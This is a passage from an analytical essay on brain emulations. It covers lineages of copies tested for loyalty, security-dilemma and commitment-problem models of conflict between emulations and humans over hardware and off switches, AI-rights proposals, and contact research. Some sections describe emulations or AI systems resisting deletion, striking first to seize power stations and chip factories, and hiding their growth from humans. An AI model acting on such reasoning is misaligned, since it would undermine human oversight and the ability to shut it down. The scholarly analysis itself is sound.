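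An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter. An ordinary emulation does $4 worth of work per hour of computing, averaged over its good hours, its tired hours and its sleep. A lineage that always runs a rested copy does $8 worth on the same machine, so it can afford to pay $7 an hour for hardware. Once the rent goes above $4, the ordinary emulation can't earn enough to keep running.

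Shulman expected even larger gains from experiments. A lineage could teach a thousand copies in a thousand different ways, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs or brain surgery, though most of these would probably damage the copy. Each success would become the starting point for the next round. To pay for the experiments, the lineage would have to keep its improved workers scarce. Members who shared its aims could refrain from copying themselves, so it would not need patents or police to stop them.

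Shulman offered several reasons why someone might agree to be deleted. They might think, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity. Being deleted and replaced would then mean losing only a little memory. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a replica elsewhere. Over a third leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer leaned toward the view that the person dies. Others might see deletion as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers do for their country.

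The survey is weak support. As Shulman notes, it concerned one person with one successor, not a copy that ends while its siblings continue. Philosophers' answers also may not predict what they would do with five minutes left to live. But the argument needs only a few people to agree, because they could be copied without limit.

It also doesn't need them to start out caring about their fellow copies. Suppose a woman cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people. She cares about both equally, so she'd want each to care about the other, and she could use the lineage's training methods to bring that about.

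Shulman thought that only some form of global control would hold this back for long. National laws would not, since a country that banned such lineages would fall behind one that allowed them, perhaps within weeks. The argument applies to the case where emulations are fast and cheap. It works best for short, repeatable tasks, which AI systems also seem most likely to take over first, and less well for jobs like nursing or diplomacy, which require remembering what happened last month.

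### Testing a copy's loyalty

A lineage like this would need to trust its members. Experience changes people, and after enough of it a copy might no longer share the values it started with. Writers on the subject call this value drift. Shulman's method for preventing it goes roughly as follows:

1. Save the state of an emulation that seems to have the right motives.
2. Start many copies from it. Give them psychological tests, put them in staged situations and watch their software as they react.
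3. If they stay loyal, start the working copies from the same saved state. They are identical to the ones in the tests, so the results apply to them as well.
4. Delete each working copy after a limited time, before its values can change, and replace it with a fresh one.

A working copy couldn't easily tell whether it was in a test. It wouldn't remember earlier tests, and the testers could rerun the same scene a thousand times with small changes.

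Selection through wages would act against an emulation's love for its biological family only where that love costs money. Loyalty tests might put much more pressure on it. If I ran a lineage that guarded a power grid, one of the first tests I would stage is a tearful call from a copy's sister, asking it to break a rule for her. I would discard any saved state whose copies said yes. After some rounds, the surviving copies might still love their sisters, but they would reliably put the lineage first.

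Whether attachment to human relatives would fade depends on who tests the emulations and what they test for. Shulman's superorganisms could share any aim, including looking after the biological relatives of the person scanned. He hoped that people would select and test the first emulations for benevolence, so that the lineages descended from them would stay closer to human values.

### Always the day after the scan

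The same method could also preserve attachment, because restarting a lineage's members from a saved state keeps them from getting older. The evidence on friends and remittances comes from people who do age, so it may not apply to these emulations.

Suppose the widow's son has dinner with her, is scanned and wakes up as an emulation, and the lineage saves his state that evening. Ten years later, it is still starting copies from that state and deleting each one after a week. The lineage may have done ten thousand subjective years of work by then, but every copy remembers the dinner as something that happened no more than about a week ago. Hanson gives a separate reason for going back to early states. He thought that an emulation might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and that people would then invest in training only backups saved before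 that age.

How strong the attachment stays depends on when the lineage saves the emulation's state. Employers want experienced workers, so the lineage might save it after 20 subjective years of training. That would prevent further fading but would not restore any attachment lost during those years.

A fresh attachment may not do the mother much good, either. A copy that exists for an hour to check a contract has no time to call her. If a copy lasts a week and does call, she will be talking to a son who can't remember any of his calls to her from the past ten years and is surprised at how old she looks. If she has died, every new copy has to hear the news for the first time, or the lineage has to hide it. A lineage that cared only about output would look for a state saved when he wasn't thinking about her at all.

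Somebody also has to decide which copies to run and what they should do, and that person needs a long memory. Decisions about biological humans might therefore fall to the few members of the lineage who had lived longest since the scan. Their ties to human relatives would have had the most time to weaken, unless they too went back to an early state and relied on notes.

### Loyalty to people one never sees

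People don't always need contact to stay loyal. They tend graves for decades. Jews in exile prayed for a return to Jerusalem for many centuries, though hardly any of them had seen it. The psychologist Franz Neyer found that the security of the bond between adult identical twins didn't depend on how often they were in touch, although for fraternal twins it did, according to Fritz+Fränzi's *How similar are twins really?*

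The descendants of immigrants provide a rough measure of whether attachment fades. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*, an earlier Pew survey reported by The Fulcrum, and Pew's *Asian Americans, Charitable Giving and Remittances*.

| | Immigrants | Second generation | Third generation or later |
|---|---|---|---|
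| Latinos who feel a strong cultural connection to their family's origins | 81% | 71% | 63% (third only) |
| Latinos who say their country of origin is very or extremely important to how they see themselves | 70% | 57% | 47% |
| Latinos who most often call themselves just "American" | 5% | 22% | 40% |
| Asian Americans who sent money to their ancestral homeland in the past year | 32% | 15% | 4% |

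Nearly half of Latinos whose parents were both born in the United States still say that their family's country of origin matters a lot to who they are, but by that generation people have mostly stopped sending money there. The identity and remittance data cover different populations, so they aren't strictly comparable, and a grandchild often has nobody left there to send money to. Still, people seem to keep the feeling long after they stop sending money. Hmong Times' *Most Asian Americans View Their Ancestral Homelands Favorably, Except Chinese Americans* similarly reports that only 14% of Asian adults born in the United States would move to their ancestral country if they could, compared with 30% of immigrants.

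An emulation of great subjective age might still think of itself as human and sincerely observe its mother's birthday every year, yet be unwilling to give up a week's computing time when her grandchildren needed it. Old loyalties also tend to survive because other people share them, as when members of a family or congregation remind one another of their commitments. A thousand copies of one man would all remember the same mother, so they might be good at keeping up each other's loyalty to her family if they wanted to.

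Unlike an immigrant's grandchildren, who never lived in the old country, every copy of an emulation remembers life among biological humans firsthand, however many copies came before it. This gives emulations one advantage in staying attached to their human relatives. Those relatives are also still alive. Pew Research Center found that 38% of Asian Americans with immediate family in their ancestral homeland had sent money in the past year, compared with 13% of those without. A migrant's parents usually die within a few decades of the move, whereas an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 20,000 years in which it could call its mother if she lived another 20.

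## Would control of computing hardware lead to conflict?

An emulation that loved its mother and respected her neighbors would still worry if those neighbors could switch it off. The neighbors would also worry if emulations could take over the power grid. The two sides could fight even if both only wanted to be safe.

### How one side's safety threatens the other

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that much of what a country does to protect itself makes other countries less safe. Private citizens mostly escape the problem, since bars on a window threaten only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a threat, and they tended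 to overlook that their own navy already threatened Germany's trade and colonies.

Biological humans would start out with the power stations, the chip factories and the ability to switch machines off. Emulations would need secure hardware to survive. Almost any precaution by one side could look like preparation for an attack:

| Precaution | Why one side wants it | Why it alarms the other side |
|---|---|---|
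| Emulations buy a power station | No outage or unpaid bill can stop them | Nobody could switch them off if they turned violent |
| Emulations buy a chip factory | They can replace worn-out machines | They could multiply without anyone's permission |
| Biological humans put a remote off switch in every chip | They can stop an emulation that attacks the grid | One order could stop every emulation at once |
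| Biological humans register where each emulation runs | They can trace crimes and stolen copies | The register would also serve as a list of targets |

Jervis thought the danger depended on two things. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. If attacking is easier, a government that expects a war does better to start it than to wait. The second is whether anyone can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A country that builds only forts clearly isn't planning an invasion, but one that builds tanks might be.

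| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look the same | Doubly dangerous: peaceful countries behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | Doubly safe |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage matter as much as the truth. In 1914, leaders thought attack had the advantage, so each side hurried to move first. But trenches and machine guns favored defense. Jervis argued that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

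At first, attacking hardware would probably be easier than defending it. An operator can cut the power to a data center in seconds. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly 17 subjective hours to act in the minute a biological engineer took to read an alarm. Biological humans might therefore let an automatic system control the off switch, and a false alarm could then shut down thousands of emulations before anyone had time to object.

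Backups are the closest thing emulations have to forts. A stored copy can't attack anyone, and keeping copies in ten countries would make a surprise attack much less useful. But Jervis points out that forts can also protect an aggressor, and that Hitler built a line of them. Similarly, an emulation with safe backups has less to fear from starting a fight. Spare processors are more like tanks. They could be used to attack, because the chips that run an extra accountant could also run an extra hacker.

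Some scholars doubt that these two variables matter so much. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, designing hardware for defense would help less than Jervis's table suggests. But the dilemma may cause fewer conflicts than its reputation suggests. According to Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Jervis himself later argued that it did not cause the Cold War. Besides fearing each other, emulations and biological humans would have real disagreements, especially over who may delete or copy an emulation.

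### When nobody trusts the police

Emulations and biological humans would normally live under governments that could protect both. The security dilemma becomes serious when a government collapses, or when one group stops trusting it. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, Posen (1993) studied what happened to ethnic groups that suddenly had to protect themselves as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

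These groups had fairly simple weapons, so their strength depended largely on how many committed soldiers they could raise. A group's solidarity threatened its neighbors. Each group judged the others by what they had done the last time nobody restrained them. By Posen's figures, nearly 500,000 Serbs died in the Second World War, when a Croatian fascist government was allied with Germany. Croats had lost some 200,000 people and also had reasons to fear Serbs.

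In the spring of 1990, Croatia reclassified its Serbs as a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath. By October the Yugoslav army had begun impounding the heavy weapons stored in Croatia, and the Croats sped up their own preparations. Many Serbs in Croatia lived in isolated pockets that Serbia could rescue only by attacking. Serbia also expected its military advantage to shrink, which gave it a reason to attack soon.

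A data center full of emulations would be like one of those pockets. It would sit on someone else's territory, depend on someone else's electricity and be nearly impossible to move in a hurry. Emulations elsewhere might believe that only a quick attack could save it. Posen also noted that arms depots tempt both sides, because a group can use stolen weapons at once. A warehouse of chips would tempt emulations even more, because it would provide both weapons and soldiers.

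Posen thought Russia and Ukraine were in less danger. Both had nuclear weapons on their soil, their shared history was less bloody, and most Russians in Ukraine did not live in small, isolated pockets. He warned that removing Ukraine's nuclear weapons would make Russia stronger and Ukraine more nationalistic, which could be dangerous. Ukraine gave them up in the 1990s, and Russia invaded in 2014. His warning seems right in hindsight, though fear alone probably doesn't explain that war.

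Emulations and biological humans have an advantage over the Serbs and Croats, because they have never fought each other and have no massacres to remember. But all later emulations would judge biological humans by how the first few emulations were treated.

### A game about hardware

Suppose emulations and biological humans can each hold back or strike. If the emulations strike, they seize the power stations and chip factories. If biological humans strike, they shut the emulations down and take their machines. The invented scores below run from 0 (the side loses everything) to 10 (it is safe and controls everything), with the emulations' score first.

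| | Biological humans hold back | Biological humans strike |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations hold back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Emulations strike | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If biological humans hold back, the emulations get 8 by holding back and 10 by striking. If biological humans strike, the emulations get 0 by holding back and 2 by striking. Striking is better either way, and the same is true for biological humans. Both sides therefore strike and end up with 2, although both could have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Playing it repeatedly can make cooperation rational, because each player can punish the other for striking in the previous round, but a successful strike on the hardware would leave no one able to punish the attacker.

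The next example changes only the value of a successful surprise attack, from 10 to 6. That value might fall if computers erased themselves when someone broke in, or if the winner needed skills that only the loser had.

| | Biological humans hold back | Biological humans strike |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations hold back | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| Emulations strike | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a side that strikes while the other holds back gets 6 instead of 8. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. But mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still gets 2 by striking and 0 by holding back. Each side's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If *q* is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth 8*q* on average and striking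 is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one half.

A third change would remove the need for trust. If a side that holds back and is attacked gets 3 instead of 0, perhaps because it has safe backups, holding back is better whatever the other side does. Jervis thought the fear of being caught unprepared was the main driver of the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what other countries did. Austria had strong neighbors on every side, and it claimed a right to interfere in their affairs. An emulation with a single machine and no backup would be vulnerable like Austria.

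### Would contracts and property rights help?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a similar prisoner's dilemma to model conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ somewhat from ours. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein think current law helps to create this dilemma, because an AI system is the property of a company that wants to replace any system with the wrong goals. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the company.

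Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Suppose that when humans exploit an AI that obeys, this right raises the AI's result from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' result from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), so there is no war. But the AI does badly, because humans still prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000).

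This peace is fragile. If attacking alone is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That leaves them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so no version of the right produces a stable peace. The right would also be hard to trust, because keeping it costs humans money every day. This is a reason to doubt that a ban on deleting emulations would be enough by itself.

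Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make small, enforceable deals, such as trading computing time for a cure for a cancer. Salib explained to Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the two sides can fight an all-out war only once but can trade repeatedly. In a made-up example where each side gains 100 from every round of trade, after 21 rounds peace is worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

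The two sides could still attack each other even if they trade. A side that is sure of being attacked gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting, so the two sides would still need some trust. Property rights would also let emulations buy the power stations and chip factories whose purchase would alarm biological humans.

In some ways the proposal suits emulations better than AI. An emulated lawyer would already know how courts work and might have biological friends willing to testify for her. Filan objected that reputation might be enough without courts, and Salib replied that it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Reputation might work unusually well for copies of the same emulation, since one copy's broken promise would reveal something about the others. That would encourage honesty, but thousands of copies could also be punished for something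 one of them did.

The model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* treats each side as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this for AI by arguing that copies with identical goals might act as one, but this wouldn't be true of emulations of different people. The model is also nearly the only formal one of its kind, according to *From Conflict to Coexistence*. It applies only to AI systems of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which can't easily defeat humanity. Costly early emulations would be weaker than that, and a huge population of fast ones might be stronger. Emulations might pass quickly through the range where the model applies.

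### Why a growing population can't promise restraint

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. The two sides may fail to reach it because each hides its true strength, or because one side can't be trusted to keep the deal, which is called a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power can create this problem and lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

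Suppose the emulated population is doubling every month. Biological humans have a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance next year. Everything the two sides own is worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 80 for the winner.

| | Biological humans | Emulations |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 70% of 80 = 56 | 30% of 80 = 24 |
| A permanent 60–40 deal | 60 | 40 |
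| War next year | 20% of 80 = 16 | 80% of 80 = 64 |
| The most biological humans can hope to keep in peace next year | 36 | 64 |

Both sides prefer the 60–40 deal to war this year. But by next year the emulations could expect 64 from fighting, so they would have no reason to settle for 40. They might sincerely promise today to accept 40 forever, but biological humans couldn't enforce the promise. Biological humans can expect 56 if they attack now and at most 36 if they wait, so they might attack emulations who had done them no harm.

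In general, a declining side that cares mainly about the long run will attack if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of everything that a war would destroy. In the example, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.2. If the war would destroy 40% instead of 20%, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than 0.4, and biological humans do better to wait. A more destructive war can make peace easier to keep.

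When a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the threshold for war is a shift of 25 percentage points in a side's chance of winning. Powell shows that much the same calculation applies to first-strike advantages and to bargaining over sources of power. If striking first instead of being struck raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 points, no division of what is in dispute will make both sides prefer to wait. Israel and its neighbors bargained over a source of power when they negotiated over the Golan Heights. Biological humans could probably sell emulations a few chips at a time without much danger, but selling them the only advanced chip factory might shift the odds enough to make war more attractive than the sale.

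Slow change is safer because the side gaining power can keep the peace by offering generous terms while it is still weak. If emulations took fifty years to become dominant, most biological humans alive at the start might die before the terms got worse. An emulation population that doubled every month would leave no time for this period of generous terms.

Emulations could sometimes be the side losing power. If biological humans' governments planned to install an off switch in every chip by next summer, emulations would have a reason to act before then, even if the governments sincerely promised to use the switch only against criminals. An off switch that emulations could never remove would solve the biological humans' commitment problem, but it would leave emulations relying on a promise from whoever controlled it.

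### If processor time is easy to steal

How quickly power could shift depends partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights over processor time, but more likely to destabilize international politics if processor time were easy to steal.

Computer theft would matter much more than it does today because a stolen computer could immediately run another thief. Suppose 1,000 copies of one emulation learn to break into ordinary computers, and each copy captures one machine a day and runs a new copy on it. After ten days there would be about a million copies. Governments that feared this would have a strong reason to attack at the first sign of a break-in, and honest emulations would have a strong reason to fear being mistaken for thieves. Secure computers would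 remove most of this danger, whoever owned them.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. That fits Powell's argument about rapid shifts in power. They tentatively favored developing it openly, with free software, but only if the computers that run emulations can be secured, because otherwise publishing the methods would also help the thieves.

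In the slow-and-costly case, stealing processor time would be very hard. One emulation needs 20,000 closely linked chips, and a million stolen laptops couldn't replace them. At roughly 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 14 megawatts, enough electricity for more than 10,000 American homes, so somebody would notice the theft.

### An enemy that can afford to lose

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker minds the losses. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people on the attacking side would each face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism, whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, would treat the loss of 90% of them much as it treats routine deletions. It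 could then replace them using hardware built with resources captured in the war. If its hardware doubled every month, it would return to its original size in a little over three months.

Mutual fear of destruction might restrain two ordinary populations, but in the hardware game it would restrain only one side. That side would know its rival was not restrained and might attack first out of fear. The ordinary power in Shulman's scenario could include emulations as well as biological humans, and both would have good reason to want protection from such a rival.

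Most emulations would probably fall somewhere between the two. An ordinary emulation with a backup would have less to fear from a war than a biological human, but it couldn't count on anyone having the money to restart it afterward. A superorganism might also be less resilient than Shulman's example suggests. If retaliation destroyed the few factories that can make advanced chips, the superorganism might need years to replace what it had lost.

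### A few data centers or many machines

In the slow-and-costly case, biological humans would have the advantage. The emulations would live in a handful of enormous data centers that are easy to find and to disable by damaging the power lines or cooling. The emulations couldn't do much harm in a war, so biological humans would have little reason to strike first. The emulations would still be in danger because, as Jervis noted, a country with little to lose from conflict gives others few guarantees of its good behavior. An emulation's best protection would be biological friends in the government or on the data center's staff.

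In the fast-and-cheap case, emulations might run on millions of machines in many countries, often in the same buildings as the computers that handle payments and hospital records. Biological humans couldn't shut them all down without severely harming themselves. That would discourage an attack, but biological humans could also no longer use shutdown to restrain emulations.

The most dangerous period might be the transition from the first case to the second. Biological humans could still win a war then, but both sides would see that this might soon change. The emulations would therefore have a reason to hide their growth until it was complete.

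### Inspection, shared hardware and mixed sides

Inspectors could reduce the danger by telling each side what the other is building. In the slow-and-costly case this would be fairly easy, because they could learn most of what mattered from an electricity meter. For a world of fast emulations, Shulman suggested joint inspection teams of copies from every lineage in an alliance. The teams would work inside software that everyone could check, send only short public messages, and regularly return to a saved state so that they couldn't pass secrets to their own side.

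Biological inspectors couldn't return to a saved state, and if emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, an inspector who took a day off would miss nearly three years of their activity. Biological humans would therefore have to rely on emulated inspectors, perhaps chosen from people with a long record of caring about biological humans. But inspection can't solve a commitment problem. In the example with the doubling population, everybody knew the true numbers, and biological humans attacked because of them.

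Shared hardware might do more to prevent war. If emulations and hospitals relied on the same generators, and each side supplied parts that the other's machines needed, a war would destroy more of what both sides wanted. In the example, raising the share destroyed from 20% to 40% made waiting better than attacking. Shared ownership on paper would deter war less, because the winner could cancel the loser's shares. The dependence would also have to last, because the original problem would return if emulations ran a chip factory that no longer needed biological suppliers.

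These games all assume that all emulations are on one side and all biological humans are on the other. In practice, a dispute over a power station would probably set one company or country against another, with emulations and biological humans working for both. Posen thought the many Russians in Ukraine's army made it harder for Ukraine to act against its Russian residents. Similarly, if emulations helped guard the off switch and biological engineers helped run the emulations' power station, neither group could easily plan a surprise attack on the other.

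Having both emulations and biological humans on each side wouldn't prevent every war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to warn that countries might attack a rival that is about to develop superhuman AI. They could also fear a rival that is about to run a million emulated engineers, and attack for the same reason. Emulations and biological humans might then die defending the same data center against an army that also included both.

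## Would contact and trade keep the peace?

If emulations and biological humans worked on both sides of every dispute, they would also get to know one another and do business together. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether contact between groups makes them friendlier to each other. In the best experiments, contact helps a little, mostly by making people friendlier to the individuals they have met. Trade can do more, but only while each side supplies something the other can't easily copy or take.

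### Four conditions for useful contact

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis in 1954, after studies suggested that desegregated housing and workplaces had reduced white Americans' prejudice against Black people. He wrote of casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble", but he thought contact would reduce prejudice if the groups met as equals, shared a goal, cooperated to reach it, and had the support of authorities, law or custom.

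| Condition | Slow-and-costly case | Fast-and-cheap case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status | Partly met: an emulation could be a respected colleague, but someone in the building could pause it | Hard to meet: biological humans would be too slow to work as equals |
| Common goals | Easy: both might want a research project to succeed | Possible: both might want to prevent a power failure |
| Cooperation | Easy at one to five times human speed | Only by message, or with an emulation that slows down |
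| Support of authorities | Depends on the laboratory and the law | Depends on emulated authorities as well as biological ones |

A few experiments have varied one condition at a time. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) describes one in Mexico, in which Greene and colleagues had supporters of rival parties work together on a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally toward the reward, and others that only one partner's answers would count. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only in pairs whose answers counted equally. Biological colleagues' goodwill toward an emulation might therefore fade if they did not treat it as an equal.

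Contact may improve attitudes only when people have to cooperate closely enough to frustrate each other. In a factory in West Bengal, Ghosh put some Hindu workers in all-Hindu teams and others in teams with Muslims. Mixing lowered output on assembly lines, where workers had to coordinate constantly, but not on tasks that people could do separately. Yet it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes only on the assembly lines. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would have good reason to avoid that kind of work with biological humans, because each ten-second wait would feel like almost three hours.

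### How much does contact help?

The case for contact long rested on *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), a review of 515 studies covering about 250,000 people. It found that people with more contact were less prejudiced in 94% of the samples, with an average correlation between contact and prejudice of about −0.21. The effect seemed to extend beyond the people met to the rest of their group, and even to groups that had taken no part. Allport's conditions appeared to be helpful but not necessary.

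However, only 5% of those studies were experiments. Most of the others were surveys, and tolerant people are more likely to seek out members of other groups. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore covers only studies that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 studies that qualified. The average reduction was 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.25 when the prejudice concerned race, ethnicity, religion or immigration. But the larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. None of the studies of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

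Researchers can guard against selective reporting by registering a study, which means announcing in advance what they will measure. Registered studies find much less:

| Review | What it covers | Average effect, in standard deviations | Registered studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | None of the experiments had an advance plan |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized studies | 0.39 | 0.02 (three studies) |
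| Lowe | 41 registered experiments | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 randomized experiments, in person only | 0.29 | 0.15 |

An effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. Lowe also estimates that about a quarter of future contact programs would make relations slightly worse. Experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest, even when contact went on for weeks. Norwegian recruits who shared a room with members of an ethnic minority for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. *Rearranging the Desk Chairs* describes an experiment that randomly assigned seats to over two thousand Hungarian schoolchildren and found no effect on discrimination against Roma.

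The newest review is somewhat more hopeful. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, found an average effect of 0.15 even among registered experiments, and very few cases in which contact clearly backfired. Clochard also had outside readers rate the experiments against Allport's conditions, and they judged that none fully met any of them. Surprisingly, experiments with stronger common goals had smaller effects, although this is only a correlation.

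The result in Lowe's review most relevant to emulations is that online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than contact in person. Six of the seven online experiments used only text messages, which an emulation could exchange with a biological human without revealing its speed. The effects may be larger because writing to a stranger is less stressful than meeting one, but also because online participants may be quicker to guess what the researchers want to hear. Six of the seven studies paired supporters of opposing political parties, so the advantage might not carry over to other groups.

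All these experiments tested people who knew fairly little about the other group. A new emulation has spent its whole life among biological humans and has little to learn about them. Biological humans would know much less about emulations, so early contact would probably change their attitudes more. For the emulation, contact would mainly help keep old attachments from fading, an effect these experiments didn't measure.

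### Does liking one person spread to the group?

Salma Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, reports an experiment with Christians in northern Iraq who had fled the Islamic State. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur football teams and gave each one three extra players for a two-month league. She randomly chose which teams got Muslim players and which got Christian ones.

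Christians on mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were 13 points more likely to say they would accept a mixed team next season, and six months later they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. Away from football, Mousa found no clear change in whether the players used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul, whether they attended a mixed dinner, or how comfortable they were with the idea of Muslim neighbors.

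Lowe found something similar in his own experiment with Indian cricketers, published in 2021. He randomly assigned men to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and randomized their opponents. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends with men from other castes who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker and stayed within the village. Playing against other castes didn't help and may have done some harm.

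Lowe found that contact had a smaller effect on attitudes to the whole group than on relations that included the people met, by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations across the experiments that measured both. Clochard found benefits of both kinds, so it isn't settled how far the benefits spread. If they do spread weakly, one explanation is that people treat a likable member of another group as an exception. An engineer who is a biological human might grow fond of the emulation she works with and conclude that it is "not like the others".

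Meeting more people may help with this. In another experiment that Lowe describes, Hindus worked for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person created stronger personal ties, but only those who worked with several changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behavior toward them.

Copying complicates the lesson, because a person could meet many emulations but only one personality. A patient who met fifty copies of one emulated nurse would have little reason to change her mind about emulations descended from other people. But if she came to trust one copy, she would have fairly good evidence about the rest of its lineage, at least until the copies had lived apart for a long time. If most emulations were copies of a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, someone who knew thirty of the largest lineages well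 would know a large part of the emulated population.

In the slow-and-costly case, very few biological humans would meet an emulation. If there were 100 emulations and each got to know 1,000 people, they would reach one person in 80,000. Everyone else would have to form an opinion secondhand, but there is some evidence that contact can improve attitudes even among people who don't take part. *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) studied farming and herding communities in Nigeria that had been fighting each other. Ten communities set up mixed committees to spend $27,000 on projects such as wells, held public forums, and had help with mediation, while five got nothing. After 18 months, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes and felt safer, although most of them had not taken part. The program included much more than contact,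 so it's hard to tell which part worked.

### Keeping to one's own kind

The most worrying experiment for a city of emulations took place in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. Scacco and Warren (*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, 2018) surveyed 849 young men and offered most of them a free 16-week computer course. Some classes mixed the two religions and others had only one. Afterward, each man repeatedly divided 100 naira (about 50 cents) between himself and another participant, whose first name revealed his religion.

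| | Average gift to own religion | Average gift to other religion |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 25.7 naira | 23.8 naira |
| Single-religion class | 31.6 naira | 26.2 naira |
| Mixed class | 29.9 naira | 28.3 naira |

The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice, and their students discriminated about as much as men who had taken no course. The students in single-religion classes discriminated almost three times as much, because they had become much more generous to members of their own religion. They also gave members of the other religion slightly more than men without the course did. Scacco and Warren suggest that mixed company helps partly by leaving less time for bonding with one's own group.

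Lowe found no general pattern in five experiments that could test whether time spent only with one's own group causes harm, so Kaduna may be unusual. But the men in Kaduna spent only a few hours a week in class. Fast emulations would spend centuries of subjective time almost entirely with one another, and might become devoted to their neighbors without disliking biological humans.

Putting people together can also have risks. In Lebanon, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) assigned Lebanese and Syrian refugee youths to mixed or separate classes. Mixed classes had little effect on prejudice and somewhat reduced the students' willingness to engage with the other group afterward. Lowe mentions that they may simply have had enough contact for a while. An emulation might react the same way after a ten-minute meeting that felt like a week.

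### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Trade doesn't require either side to like the other, or biological humans to be the best at anything. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The gains depend on comparative advantage, meaning which country gives up less of one good to produce another.

Suppose that an emulation with a robot body and a biological human can both write reports and repair pipes:

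| | Reports in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Biological human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

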